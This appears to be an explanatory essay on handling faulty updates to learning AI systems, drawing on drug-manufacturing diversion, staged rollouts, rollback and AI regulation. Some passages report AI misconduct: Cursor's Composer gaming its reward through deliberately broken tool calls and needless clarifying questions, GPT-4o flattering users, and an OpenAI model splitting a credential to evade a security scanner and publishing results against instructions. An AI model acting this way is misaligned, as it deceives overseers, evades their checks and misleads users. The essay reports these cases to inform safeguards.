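A developer that tests every lot and studies its learning process will still sometimes release a bad update. It then has to stop the update from reaching more users, deal with the answers the system has already given, and find the cause. Drug makers rely on diversion, removing suspect material from the product stream while the line keeps running.

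### How a drug line handles a faulty feed

EMA expects a manufacturer to decide in advance what will trigger diversion, what will end it, and what must be true before staff collect tablets again. Staff may quarantine the diverted material, keeping it apart from the product while they test it and decide what to do with it. A line can make poor tablets while it starts up or shuts down, so some diversion is routine and usually needs no investigation. Unexpected or frequent faults do need investigation.

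A funnel plot helps to set the trigger. It shows how large an error the blender can absorb when a feeder runs too fast or too slow for a given length of time. The safe region narrows like a funnel as the fault lasts longer. In the guideline's example, a 20% error in the feed of active ingredient does no harm if it lasts less than 90 seconds, because the blend stays between 90% and 110% of the strength on the label.

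A single stirred tank, like the one used earlier to explain tracing, reproduces this limit if material spends an average of 130 seconds inside. This is only an illustration, since a real line has several vessels. If the feed is A% too strong for D seconds, the excess in the blend peaks at

A(1 − e^(−D/130)).

With A = 20 and D = 90, the peak is 10%. Solving for A gives the rest of the funnel:

| Length of the fault | Largest safe error |
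|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 38% |
| 80 seconds | 22% |
| 90 seconds | 20% |
| 300 seconds | 11% |
| Indefinite | 10% |

The guideline then works through three faults on a line whose manufacturer accepts errors of up to 20% for up to 80 seconds. The figures below come from the single tank.

In a single 40-second spike, the feeder delivers 20% too much, and the excess in the blend peaks at 5.3%. The manufacturer keeps collecting tablets and doesn't investigate, because it studied faults like this during development.

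In a single spike of 300 seconds, the excess passes 10% 90 seconds after the fault begins, peaks at 18%, and falls below 10% again at 376 seconds. The control system diverts everything made between those times, nearly 5 kg on a line running at 60 kg an hour. Staff can look for the cause while the line keeps running.

When there are many 40-second spikes, each is acceptable by itself, but the blender has not cleared one surplus when the next arrives. If the gaps also last 40 seconds, the excess peaks at 5.3%, 8.2%, 9.7% and 10.5%, so the fourth spike spoils some of the blend. If the gaps were longer than about a minute, the excess would never reach 10%. EMA advises the manufacturer to monitor the blend closely, divert material once any measure fails, and pause the line if the spikes continue. The manufacturer can also set a limit on how often such faults may occur.

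### Allowing for uncertainty

The manufacturer never knows the residence time exactly. If the true average could be anywhere from 110 to 150 seconds, the bad material from the 300-second spike might start to appear after 76 seconds and might not clear until 382 seconds. Diverting all the tablets from that period wastes some good ones, but catches the bad ones wherever the true average falls in that range.

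Merck built a similar margin into the limits themselves. Hurley and colleagues wanted each tablet to contain between 85% and 115% of the intended dose. They allowed for an error of 6% in the model's predictions, the most their validation test permitted. At 95% confidence, that allowance alone narrows the limits to about 95% and 105%. Variation in tablet weight narrows them slightly further.

Setting the alarm below the legal limit also makes small faults easier to catch. Engisch and Muzzio simulated a pulse of active ingredient that made 1% of a 15-minute batch too strong. A sensor with its alarm at the legal limit of 125% had to take a reading every 9 seconds to be sure of catching the pulse. With the alarm at 121.75%, a reading every 24 seconds was enough.

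A funnel plot is valid only for the process settings it was calculated for. On Merck's line, slow flow and slow blending could absorb a 30% error for up to 200 seconds, while fast settings gave much less protection. An AI developer should expect its own limits to depend on its settings too, and recalculate them when it changes the model or the pace of learning.

### Where an AI developer can divert

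An AI system has at least four points at which its developer can intervene:

| Point | What the developer diverts | Possible trigger | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | Ratings, conversations or documents | A burst of near-identical ratings | Quarantine, until someone checks it |
| Before release | A candidate checkpoint or prompt | A failed lot test | Back to the training team, while the current version stays in service |
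| In service | Live requests | A rise in complaints or failures | An older version, or a human |
| After delivery | Answers, code and saved notes | A confirmed fault | A warning or correction to the user |

Bad updates are easiest to divert before the system learns from them. If the developer of the cooking assistant rejects the faulty almond-flour document when it arrives, the developer has one document to deal with. If the developer acts a month later, it may also have to deal with notes, checkpoints and many recipes based on that document.

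The comparison with powder does not hold for faults in the weights. A drug maker can stop diverting once the bad material has washed out, but a bad update may remain in a model indefinitely, so the developer has to replace the checkpoint.

### How Cursor's discard rule backfired

Diverting training data can also change what the model learns. Cursor originally discarded Composer's training examples in which the tool call was invalid. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for those calls.

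For example, if success scored 1 and failure −1, and Composer had a 20% chance of completing a hard task, a real attempt would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call would score nothing because the software threw the example away, so breaking the call would be the better choice. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scored −1, the real attempt would again be the better choice.

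EMA similarly warns drug makers that diverting material can disturb the flow through the rest of the line. The effect is stronger in a learning system because the model can learn which behaviour keeps an example out of its training data. A developer should therefore be wary of any discard rule that depends on something the model controls. For example, removing duplicates of the same user's rating is safer than removing every conversation that ended in an error.

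In another episode, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, with no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, and nothing in the reward made it stop. Some of the questions were useful, which made the habit harder to recognise as a fault. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function.

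Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". That is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for unnecessary questions, which look like politeness to any one user and become obvious only across many conversations. They don't report how many checkpoints showed this behavior before Cursor caught it, or whether it withdrew any of them.

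### How many people meet a bad update

The developer can estimate the damage from a faulty release with a simple product:

exposure = traffic share × request rate × detection delay.

The delay runs from the update's release until the developer withdraws it. If a cooking assistant answers a million requests an hour and everyone has the update, a fault that lasts 60 hours affects up to 60 million answers.

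A staged rollout gives the update to a small share of users first. Suppose a system produces one million answers an hour, and the developer gives the update to 1% of users for a day, 10% for the next day, and then everyone. A fault that lasts for the first 60 hours affects 0.24 + 2.4 + 12 = 14.6 million answers, most of them in the final 12 hours. Keeping the update at 10% for those 12 hours would have reduced the total to 3.8 million.

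This assumes that the fault takes equally long to find at every stage. In practice, a smaller trial produces fewer complaints. Suppose one faulty answer in 10,000 leads to a complaint, every answer is faulty, and the developer needs 50 complaints before it acts. It will need 500,000 answers whatever the traffic share. Staging reduces only the exposure during the fixed part of the delay, such as the day it takes to investigate and withdraw the update:

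| Traffic share | Answers before 50 complaints | Answers during the next 24 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500,000 | 24,000,000 | 24,500,000 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 240,000 | 740,000 |

The smaller trial takes 50 hours to produce the complaints that full traffic would produce in half an hour. A developer that moves to the next stage after a day would not yet have enough feedback to judge the update. It should therefore set a minimum number of answers for each stage as well as a minimum time.

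The traffic share can also change from hour to hour. InfoQ (2025) reported that a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. If each request had the same independent chance of being affected, a user who sent ten requests in that hour had an 83% chance of being affected at least once. A trial that picks requests at random will likewise reach a much larger share of users than of requests.

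It is better to give the new version to a fixed group of users. In LinkedIn's trial of its support agent, Wang and colleagues assigned each user to one version for the whole period. If an assistant has memory, this also keeps the new version's notes away from everyone outside the group. LinkedIn tries new ways of running the agent on new, low-traffic tasks before extending them to busy ones.

Staging is harder to combine with fast learning. If only 1% of users had Cursor's current checkpoint, collecting enough feedback to train the next one would take about 100 times as long.

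### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update of April 2025 in a small trial but still released it to everyone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they appear to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

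OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. A longer trial might not have helped, because the trial measured users' approval, which flattery tends to win.

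The withdrawal took several steps:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout, and completed it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began a full return to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

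On 29 April, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The article puts ChatGPT's active users at 500 million. If each had sent GPT-4o one message a day, the updated model would have given 1.5 billion answers in the three days between full release and the start of the rollback. A trial with 1% of users would have limited that to 15 million.

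Quickly changing the system prompt was probably the right choice, but it created another configuration. Within a week, "GPT-4o" could have meant the old version, the update, or the update with a new prompt. A complaint from that Monday would be hard to interpret without a manifest. The prompt change also had less time for testing than the update it was meant to fix.

In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process, the equivalent of adding a missing property to a drug's specification. It also said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the trial results looked good.

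### Holding an update back

A holding period gives testers time to find faults before an update can do harm. Anthropic adopted one as an experiment in November 2026. The company will not use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during "the first 14 days after training" (Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposes that laws on frontier AI should limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

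The wait applies to one use of the model and does not itself delay release to customers. It interrupts a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI safety, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. He says the company may extend the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that runaway improvement would take six more generations of Claude, in which case the six waits would add only 12 weeks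 in total.

Whether 14 days is long enough to find a fault depends on how quickly faults appear. If a certain kind of problem appears on average once in 30 days of testing, the chance of seeing it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/30), which is 37% for 14 days, 86% for 60 and 95% for 90. A holding period is less useful if nobody runs tests during it, or if the restriction ends on schedule whatever the tests find. It needs criteria for ending, just as drug makers need criteria for restarting collection. Anthropic has applied something closer to that rule to its next model. It delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not satisfactory by then.

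OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model after finding faults in it. The model was built to work on its own for long periods, and OpenAI first released it to a limited group of its own staff. It did things that the existing evaluations had not covered. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential, so the model split it into pieces that the scanner did not recognise. After pausing access, OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

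Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay couldn't reproduce every failure exactly, because the model may act differently each time. OpenAI handled the problem much as a drug maker would handle a serious fault, which is to stop, investigate, correct the process, and restart only after evidence that the correction works.

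A system like Cursor's can't hold back every checkpoint for two weeks without stalling its learning. It could still hold back larger changes, such as a new reward function or tool, and release routine checkpoints after their short test.

### Circuit breakers and fallbacks

Some faults spread too quickly for a committee to respond in time, so a system may need a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that pauses it when some measurement crosses a limit. OpenAI's new monitor works this way within a single session. If the model seems to be evading a restriction, the monitor stops it and alerts the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since.

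The developer of a learning system needs separate controls for stopping the learning and for taking a version out of service. Stopping the updates keeps a fault from growing but leaves the faulty version in use. Moving users to an older version protects them, but the training software may keep learning from the bad conversations unless someone stops that too.

The limit for switching an update back on should be stricter than the limit for switching it off. Suppose the cooking assistant's breaker switches an update off when 2% of recipes ignore an allergy. If the breaker reset at 1.9%, noise could switch the update on and off all day, and users would keep getting different versions. The developer could instead keep the update off until the cause is confirmed and the update passes the lot test again.

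A breaker is useful only if there is somewhere safe to send the traffic. LinkedIn's support agent has a reserve collection of documents. When bad entries got into its search index, rebuilding the index took hours, but engineers could redirect searches to the reserve collection within minutes. The agent can also hand customers to human staff when its AI components fail. A developer that wants to fall back on an old checkpoint has to keep it ready to run, with enough computing capacity to serve all users.

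### Small faults that add up

Three changes to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, show how the guideline's repeated spikes can occur in software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a series of complaints in March and April 2026 to the following:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
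| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, to save money | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Each change had passed the company's checks. Tests of the lower reasoning setting found only a slight loss of quality, which seemed an acceptable trade for speed. The bug got through human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Weeks of internal testing showed no regressions from the instruction on length, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

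The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problem. Finding the cause of the bug took more than a week. The company has since promised broader tests for every change to the system prompt, gradual rollouts, and "soak periods", during which a change runs for a while before the rollout continues.

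OpenAI's sycophancy update went wrong in a similar way, although its changes arrived all at once. Testing every combination is rarely possible, because ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. A developer can instead test all ten together and then retest with each one left out in turn, which takes 11 tests. Anthropic used this method to find the harmful line in its prompt. If two changes do harm only in combination, removing either one will make the problem disappear, so the developer will suspect both.

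Repeated faults can build up much further in a model than in a blender. In the single-tank example, 40-second spikes with 40-second gaps could never push the excess above 11.5%, about twice the effect of one spike. In the earlier linear model of training, repeated updates can build up to 20 times the effect of one update, and without the 5% pull there is no limit. A developer should therefore limit the number of near misses in a month, as well as the size of each update and the total distance from the reference version.

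### What a rollback leaves behind

Rollback returns the system to an earlier recorded configuration, but not to the world in which that configuration was last running.

Rolling back also discards good learning along with the bad. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, users lost any benefit from the fresher data and better use of memory. For a system like Composer, going back three days would undo about 14 updates. The developer could retrain on the feedback from those three days, but that feedback came from interactions with the withdrawn checkpoints. Jackson and colleagues try to avoid such mismatched data because it makes training harder and increases the risk of optimising a reward past the point where it helps users.

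An old checkpoint may not work with the rest of the current system. If the cooking assistant has gained a shopping tool since the checkpoint was last used, restoring only the weights produces a combination that nobody has tested. The developer should restore every shared component listed in the manifest, or test the new combination before deploying it. It should also check why it replaced the old version, in case the rollback brings back a security flaw.

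Saved memories are harder to roll back. OpenAI reported that users' memories sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If a flattering model saves a note that the user's business plan is brilliant, a better model may later read that note. Restoring all memories to their state before the update would remove the note, but it would also delete useful ones saved since then, such as a record of the user's nut allergy.

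A developer can quarantine the notes an AI system wrote during an incident and review them by type. For example, a cooking assistant could keep using a new note to avoid a food, because the worst result of an error is a duller recipe. It should set aside any new note that lists a food as safe until the user confirms it.

Bad conversations may also have entered the training data for a later model, as with OpenAI's goblins. A rollback should therefore include searching every dataset that used conversations from the affected period.

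### Recalling answers

Users can't return bad advice the way they can return recalled tablets. A user may have baked the cake, sent the angry email or left the job before the developer notices anything wrong. The developer can then only tell people quickly and help them repair the damage.

Good logs can make such a recall much narrower than a drug recall. Suppose the faulty cooking assistant has given 24 million answers, and one in a thousand recommends almond flour. The developer can warn only the people who received those 24,000 answers. If 2% of the answers went to users with a saved nut allergy, those 480 warnings are urgent and should go out by phone or email, because a message inside the app would reach only people who open it again. The other recipients still need a warning, since some will have a nut allergy they never mentioned or will have cooked for someone with one.

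Code is harder to recall because it spreads. Cursor counts it as a success when Composer's edits stay in a user's project, so a flawed edit can remain in use long after Cursor withdraws the checkpoint that wrote it. Cursor could use its records to list the affected edits and offer a correction for each. By then, though, the user may have changed the code, copied it elsewhere or shipped it to customers Cursor doesn't know about.

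OpenAI met this problem when its long-running model posted a research result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI removed the post quickly, but others had already seen it and used the method in their own work. One of them was an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, which found the post during an evaluation and built on it. The result was useful, so the copying did little harm. If it had contained a subtle error, OpenAI would have had to trace the error through other people's projects without the help of its own logs.

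## What the law counts as a new version, and who answers for it

A developer that can test, trace and withdraw its updates still needs to know which ones it may release without seeking permission. Medical device and vehicle regulators have rules for this, and the European Union and California have written rules specifically for AI. All of these rules allow some changes under an existing approval or report and require new steps for the rest, but they differ on which changes need those steps.

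### Medical devices: approval in advance

In the United States, makers of many medical devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device, and usually need it again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Software that improves through retraining could therefore need a new application for every improvement. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that makers can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again.

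FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what the plan should contain for devices that use AI. The current edition, FDA's reissue of August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends to make and how the device should perform after each one.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against limits set in advance, and deliver the update to users.
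- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The guidance is only a recommendation, but a maker has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can then seek to have the device seized or seek a court order against the maker.

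A plan can cover retraining on more data of the same kind, new sources of the same input, and better performance for a particular group of patients. It cannot change the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, software analyses photographs of skin lesions for a doctor. The maker may add two smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications, but needs a new application for a heat-sensing camera or a version that patients use themselves. The August edition includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

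In another example, an alarm detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker retrains it under the plan and finds that it can now predict instability. Advertising this ability would require a new application, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. The maker in this example knows about the new ability and wants to sell it, but a general-purpose assistant might gain an ability that its developer neither wants nor knows about.

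### Automatic and local updates

The FDA will consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, including plans for devices that adapt continuously as they are used. The maker has to say how often it expects updates and should set limits on what those updates may change. The agency considers such plans more complicated and recommends that makers discuss them with it before applying.

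The maker must also say whether every device will receive the same update. If updates will differ between hospitals or patients, the plan must explain which local conditions justify the difference. In the guidance's example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new model only at the hospitals concerned. This is allowed if the maker follows the protocol. If the maker has to use a different method of establishing the correct answers, it needs a new application, even though the plan listed the change.

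The maker has to test each modified device against both the original and the last modified version. This guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues found when each update only had to be nearly as good as the one before. If the maker cannot resolve an update's failure, it must record the result and keep the update out of the device. Rollback appears only as a question for the maker to consider.

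The original version also remains the legal reference for later devices, even as the product changes. Many devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA authorised before those changes.

### What the EU calls a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A system's provider is usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. A company that uses the system in its work is a deployer.

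Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as amended in July. A change made after release is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. The amendments did not change this definition, which dates from 2024. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

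The definition depends on a change's effects, so the size of the change is a poor guide. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, tests it on a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it for promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis | Probably, if the assessment did not anticipate this |
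| It uses the software for every advertised job | Unclear, though more people are affected |
| It retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, since accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| It changes the scoring and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, though no code or training data has changed |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on what the vendor planned for |

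Retraining on recent applications is the closest of these cases to continual learning, and it is one of the unclear ones. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject when CERRE published the paper in June 2026.

Article 43(4) of the Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Stating only that the weights will change is therefore unlikely to be enough. The provider would also need to say how performance may change, for example by setting a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants.

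CERRE observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which affects who has to reassess the system later. A broad plan saves the provider work, but someone has to check that the evidence supports all of it, or a provider could avoid the definition by predicting every change.

Even a properly planned update to one product can cause problems in another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two now receive scores unlike those they were tested on and may perform worse, although neither has changed. Approving each product separately leaves nobody clearly responsible for testing the combination.

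Article 15(4) of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose the hiring software favours applicants from certain schools. The retailer hires them, some do well, and their records become new training data, but the software gets no data on how the rejected applicants would have performed. The provider has to address that feedback loop even if each update is in the plan. The Act sets no numerical limit on feedback, so a provider would have to choose its own measure, such as the value g in the earlier linear model.

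### Rules that have not started yet

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The rest of the Act is taking effect in stages, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, lists 2028 as the year the Act will be fully in effect.

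The delay matters for systems already in use. According to Recital 177 of the 2024 text, as reproduced by SpringLex, the Act will cover high-risk systems released before the starting date only if their design or intended purpose later changes significantly. The recital treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore learn from its users for years without coming under these rules, as long as no change counted as significant. For such a tool, the definition of a new version decides whether the requirements apply at all. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

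### General-purpose models and the one-third test

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and these have applied since August 2025. The rules don't specify who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the modifying company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

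Suppose training the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is 3 × 10²⁴, and each update takes 10²¹. After 144 updates, the total is 1.6% of the operations used in the original training. The updates reach the limit only if they are counted together rather than as separate modifications, and even then it takes 3,000 of them, or about 21 months at one every five hours.

Computation is easy to measure but is a poor guide to behaviour. The short training runs that weakened refusals in the experiments by Cao and colleagues used far less than a third of the computation needed to train the original models. The one-third threshold is a poor way to decide when a model needs testing again, though it may be a reasonable way to decide which companies should take on a model provider's paperwork.

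The one-third test doesn't apply when a provider keeps developing its own model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes a passage in which the Commission regards all later development from the same large pre-training run as part of "the same model's lifecycle". The provider therefore remains responsible however many updates it makes. This helps accountability, but it also means that "the same model" in EU law can include checkpoints that behave very differently.

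The EU's voluntary Code of Practice deals with those differences for the most powerful models. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a model report, which sets out the risks they found and why they consider those risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to think a material change has undermined that justification, for instance because further training or a new tool has made the model more capable. If they are making the change deliberately, they should finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

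METR's template for complying with the Code also has developers reassess their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the current model counts as similarly safe or safer. Between full assessments, the template calls for lighter tests, for example after each phase of post-training or before the model gets new tools. A developer that updates its model every five hours would have to decide whether each update counts as a phase of post-training.

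### California leaves the threshold to developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer. A series of small updates could therefore push a model over the threshold.

A developer that deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, must publish a transparency report by the day of release. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

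The law requires a report on a substantially modified model. Its duty to publish a justification applies when a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework, the document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the law somewhat more broadly, as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a report. This lets them choose a criterion that suits their systems, but two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. A developer could also choose a criterion that its usual updates will never meet. Publishing the criterion at least allows outsiders to criticise it, and the state's attorney general can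 seek penalties if a developer fails to follow its own framework.

### Software numbers for vehicles

In the EU and many other countries, car makers need type approval, which means an authority approves a design and the manufacturer may then sell every car that conforms to it. Software updates can make a car differ from the approved design after it has been sold, so UN Regulation No. 156 links the software to the approval through an identifier called the RXSWIN.

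The X stands for the number of the regulation that the software helps the car meet. Steering comes under Regulation 79, for example, so the identifier for steering software is R79SWIN. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's standard diagnostic port. If the car doesn't store it, the manufacturer can declare the software versions to the authority instead. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software covered by each identifier before and after an update, with data such as hashes to check that nobody has altered the software.

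When preparing an update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects anything covered by a type approval. If the approval has to be extended or replaced, the RXSWIN changes too; otherwise the software can change under the same RXSWIN. The RXSWIN therefore identifies the approval that covers the software, while the register, which works much like a manifest, identifies the software itself.

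The authority also assesses the manufacturer's procedures for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The system thus combines approval of a process with a readable label on each product. AI services could do the same by showing users an approval number and keeping the exact hashes in a register open to inspectors.

### One month of learning under four laws

Suppose a patient monitor, a hiring tool, a frontier language model and a car's driver-assistance system each make 144 small weight updates in a month, one every five hours, and each gain 10,000 memory entries. The example uses four systems because no single product is likely to fall under all four laws.

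| Law | The weight updates | The memory entries | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan (patient monitor) | Allowed if the plan covers automatic retraining and each update passes its tests | Could be local changes, if the plan describes them | Whether adding a note counts as modifying the device |
| EU AI Act (hiring tool) | Allowed if determined in advance; otherwise the provider must judge their effect | Part of the system, so the same test applies | Whether to judge the changes separately or together |
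| SB 53 (language model) | A new report if the developer's own criterion is met | Probably no report, since the model is the same | How much change is substantial |
| UN Regulation 156 (car) | A new number if the approval must be extended | Probably no new number | Whether learning inside the car counts as a software update |

The FDA's approach handles slow drift best. If each update lowers the monitor's sensitivity by 0.02 percentage points, the total loss after a month would be 2.88 points. Under a plan that allowed a loss of at most 2 points from the original device, the maker could not release the 101st update, and would probably have to stop earlier to allow for measurement uncertainty. But the guidance mostly concerns changes to the AI model. If the monitor has a fixed model that reads saved notes about each patient, the notes could count as a local modification or as more input data.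 A maker should describe them in its plan and ask the agency which applies.

Changes to the hiring tool's memory are easier to classify, because the EU definition refers to a change to the "AI system", which includes more than the weights. If the tool learns from managers' notes to rank existing staff for promotion, its purpose may have changed even though the model hasn't. The 144 updates are harder to classify, because the definition refers to "a change" and each update alone might have no noticeable effect on compliance. Comparing the current tool with the one originally assessed would make more sense, since the provider's evidence describes that one, but the definition does not say so explicitly.

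Under SB 53, whether the updates require a report depends on the developer's framework. If the framework counts only large training runs, the month of updates would require no report. If it counts any significant fall in a safety score since the last report, the same updates could require one in the second week. The memory entries probably fall outside the law either way, although they can change an agent's behaviour as much as training can. If the language model also came under the EU Code, the six-month deadline would require another review even if nobody had noticed a material change. By then, the system could have had more than 860 updates and 60,000 new memory entries.

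If the manufacturer sent the car's 144 updates from its own servers, it would have to assess and record each one. These updates fit well with the regulation's description of an update as a package that brings software to a new version, but a car that adjusted its own weights while driving would receive no package. Approval authorities could treat the learning software as fixed and require the manufacturer to prove limits on what the software can learn. However, the number read through the diagnostic port would not show what a particular car had learned.

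### Who signs for a drug lot

These laws make a company responsible, but they don't generally require a named person to approve each update. Under the AI Act, someone signs a declaration of conformity for a high-risk system and gives their name and position. That signature covers the whole system, including later updates within its plan.

In the United States, every drug manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject materials and finished products. Before deciding whether each lot can go on sale, the unit reviews the lot's production records and checks that someone has investigated any errors.

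In the European Union, an individual called the qualified person decides whether to release each batch of medicine, and must certify in a register that it was made and tested as the law and its marketing authorisation require. The law specifies the education and practical experience this person needs, and authorities can suspend someone accused of neglecting these duties. Qualified persons don't carry out all the tests themselves, and may rely on colleagues' work if the company has a sound quality system. But because they must certify every batch, none can leave the factory just because each department assumed another had checked it.

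The American arrangement reduces the risk that one person's mistake or absence will affect a release, while the European one makes it harder for a committee to obscure who is responsible. In both, the people who approve the product must be able to refuse it without the production team overruling them.

AI companies often have safety teams, but the teams' authority over releases varies. OpenAI, for example, released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, even though some expert testers had doubts. An independent quality unit might have stopped the release. It might also have approved it, because no release test covered flattery, and approval adds little if the records reviewed omit the property that matters.

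Signing for every lot would take only 36 hours a month if a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of 144 lots, although the reviewers would have to work in shifts because some updates would be ready at three in the morning. Reviewing the 10,000 new memory entries would take 167 hours at one minute each, and the reviewer would be reading users' private notes. Instead of reading each entry, the signatory can approve the software that writes the notes, the limits on them, and the results of tests with sample memories.

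A company could also let software release routine lots that meet every limit, with a person signing the rules in advance and reviewing the exceptions. Each record should name that person, so that every lot has a signatory.

### A lot record for an AI system

The Australian government already requires some of the necessary records for its own AI systems. *Statement 25* of its technical standard requires agencies to track model versions, and suggests recording the datasets, algorithm, training settings and software tools for each trained model and setting up a way to return to earlier versions. These details help engineers compare or rebuild a model, but they don't include who decided to release it or why.

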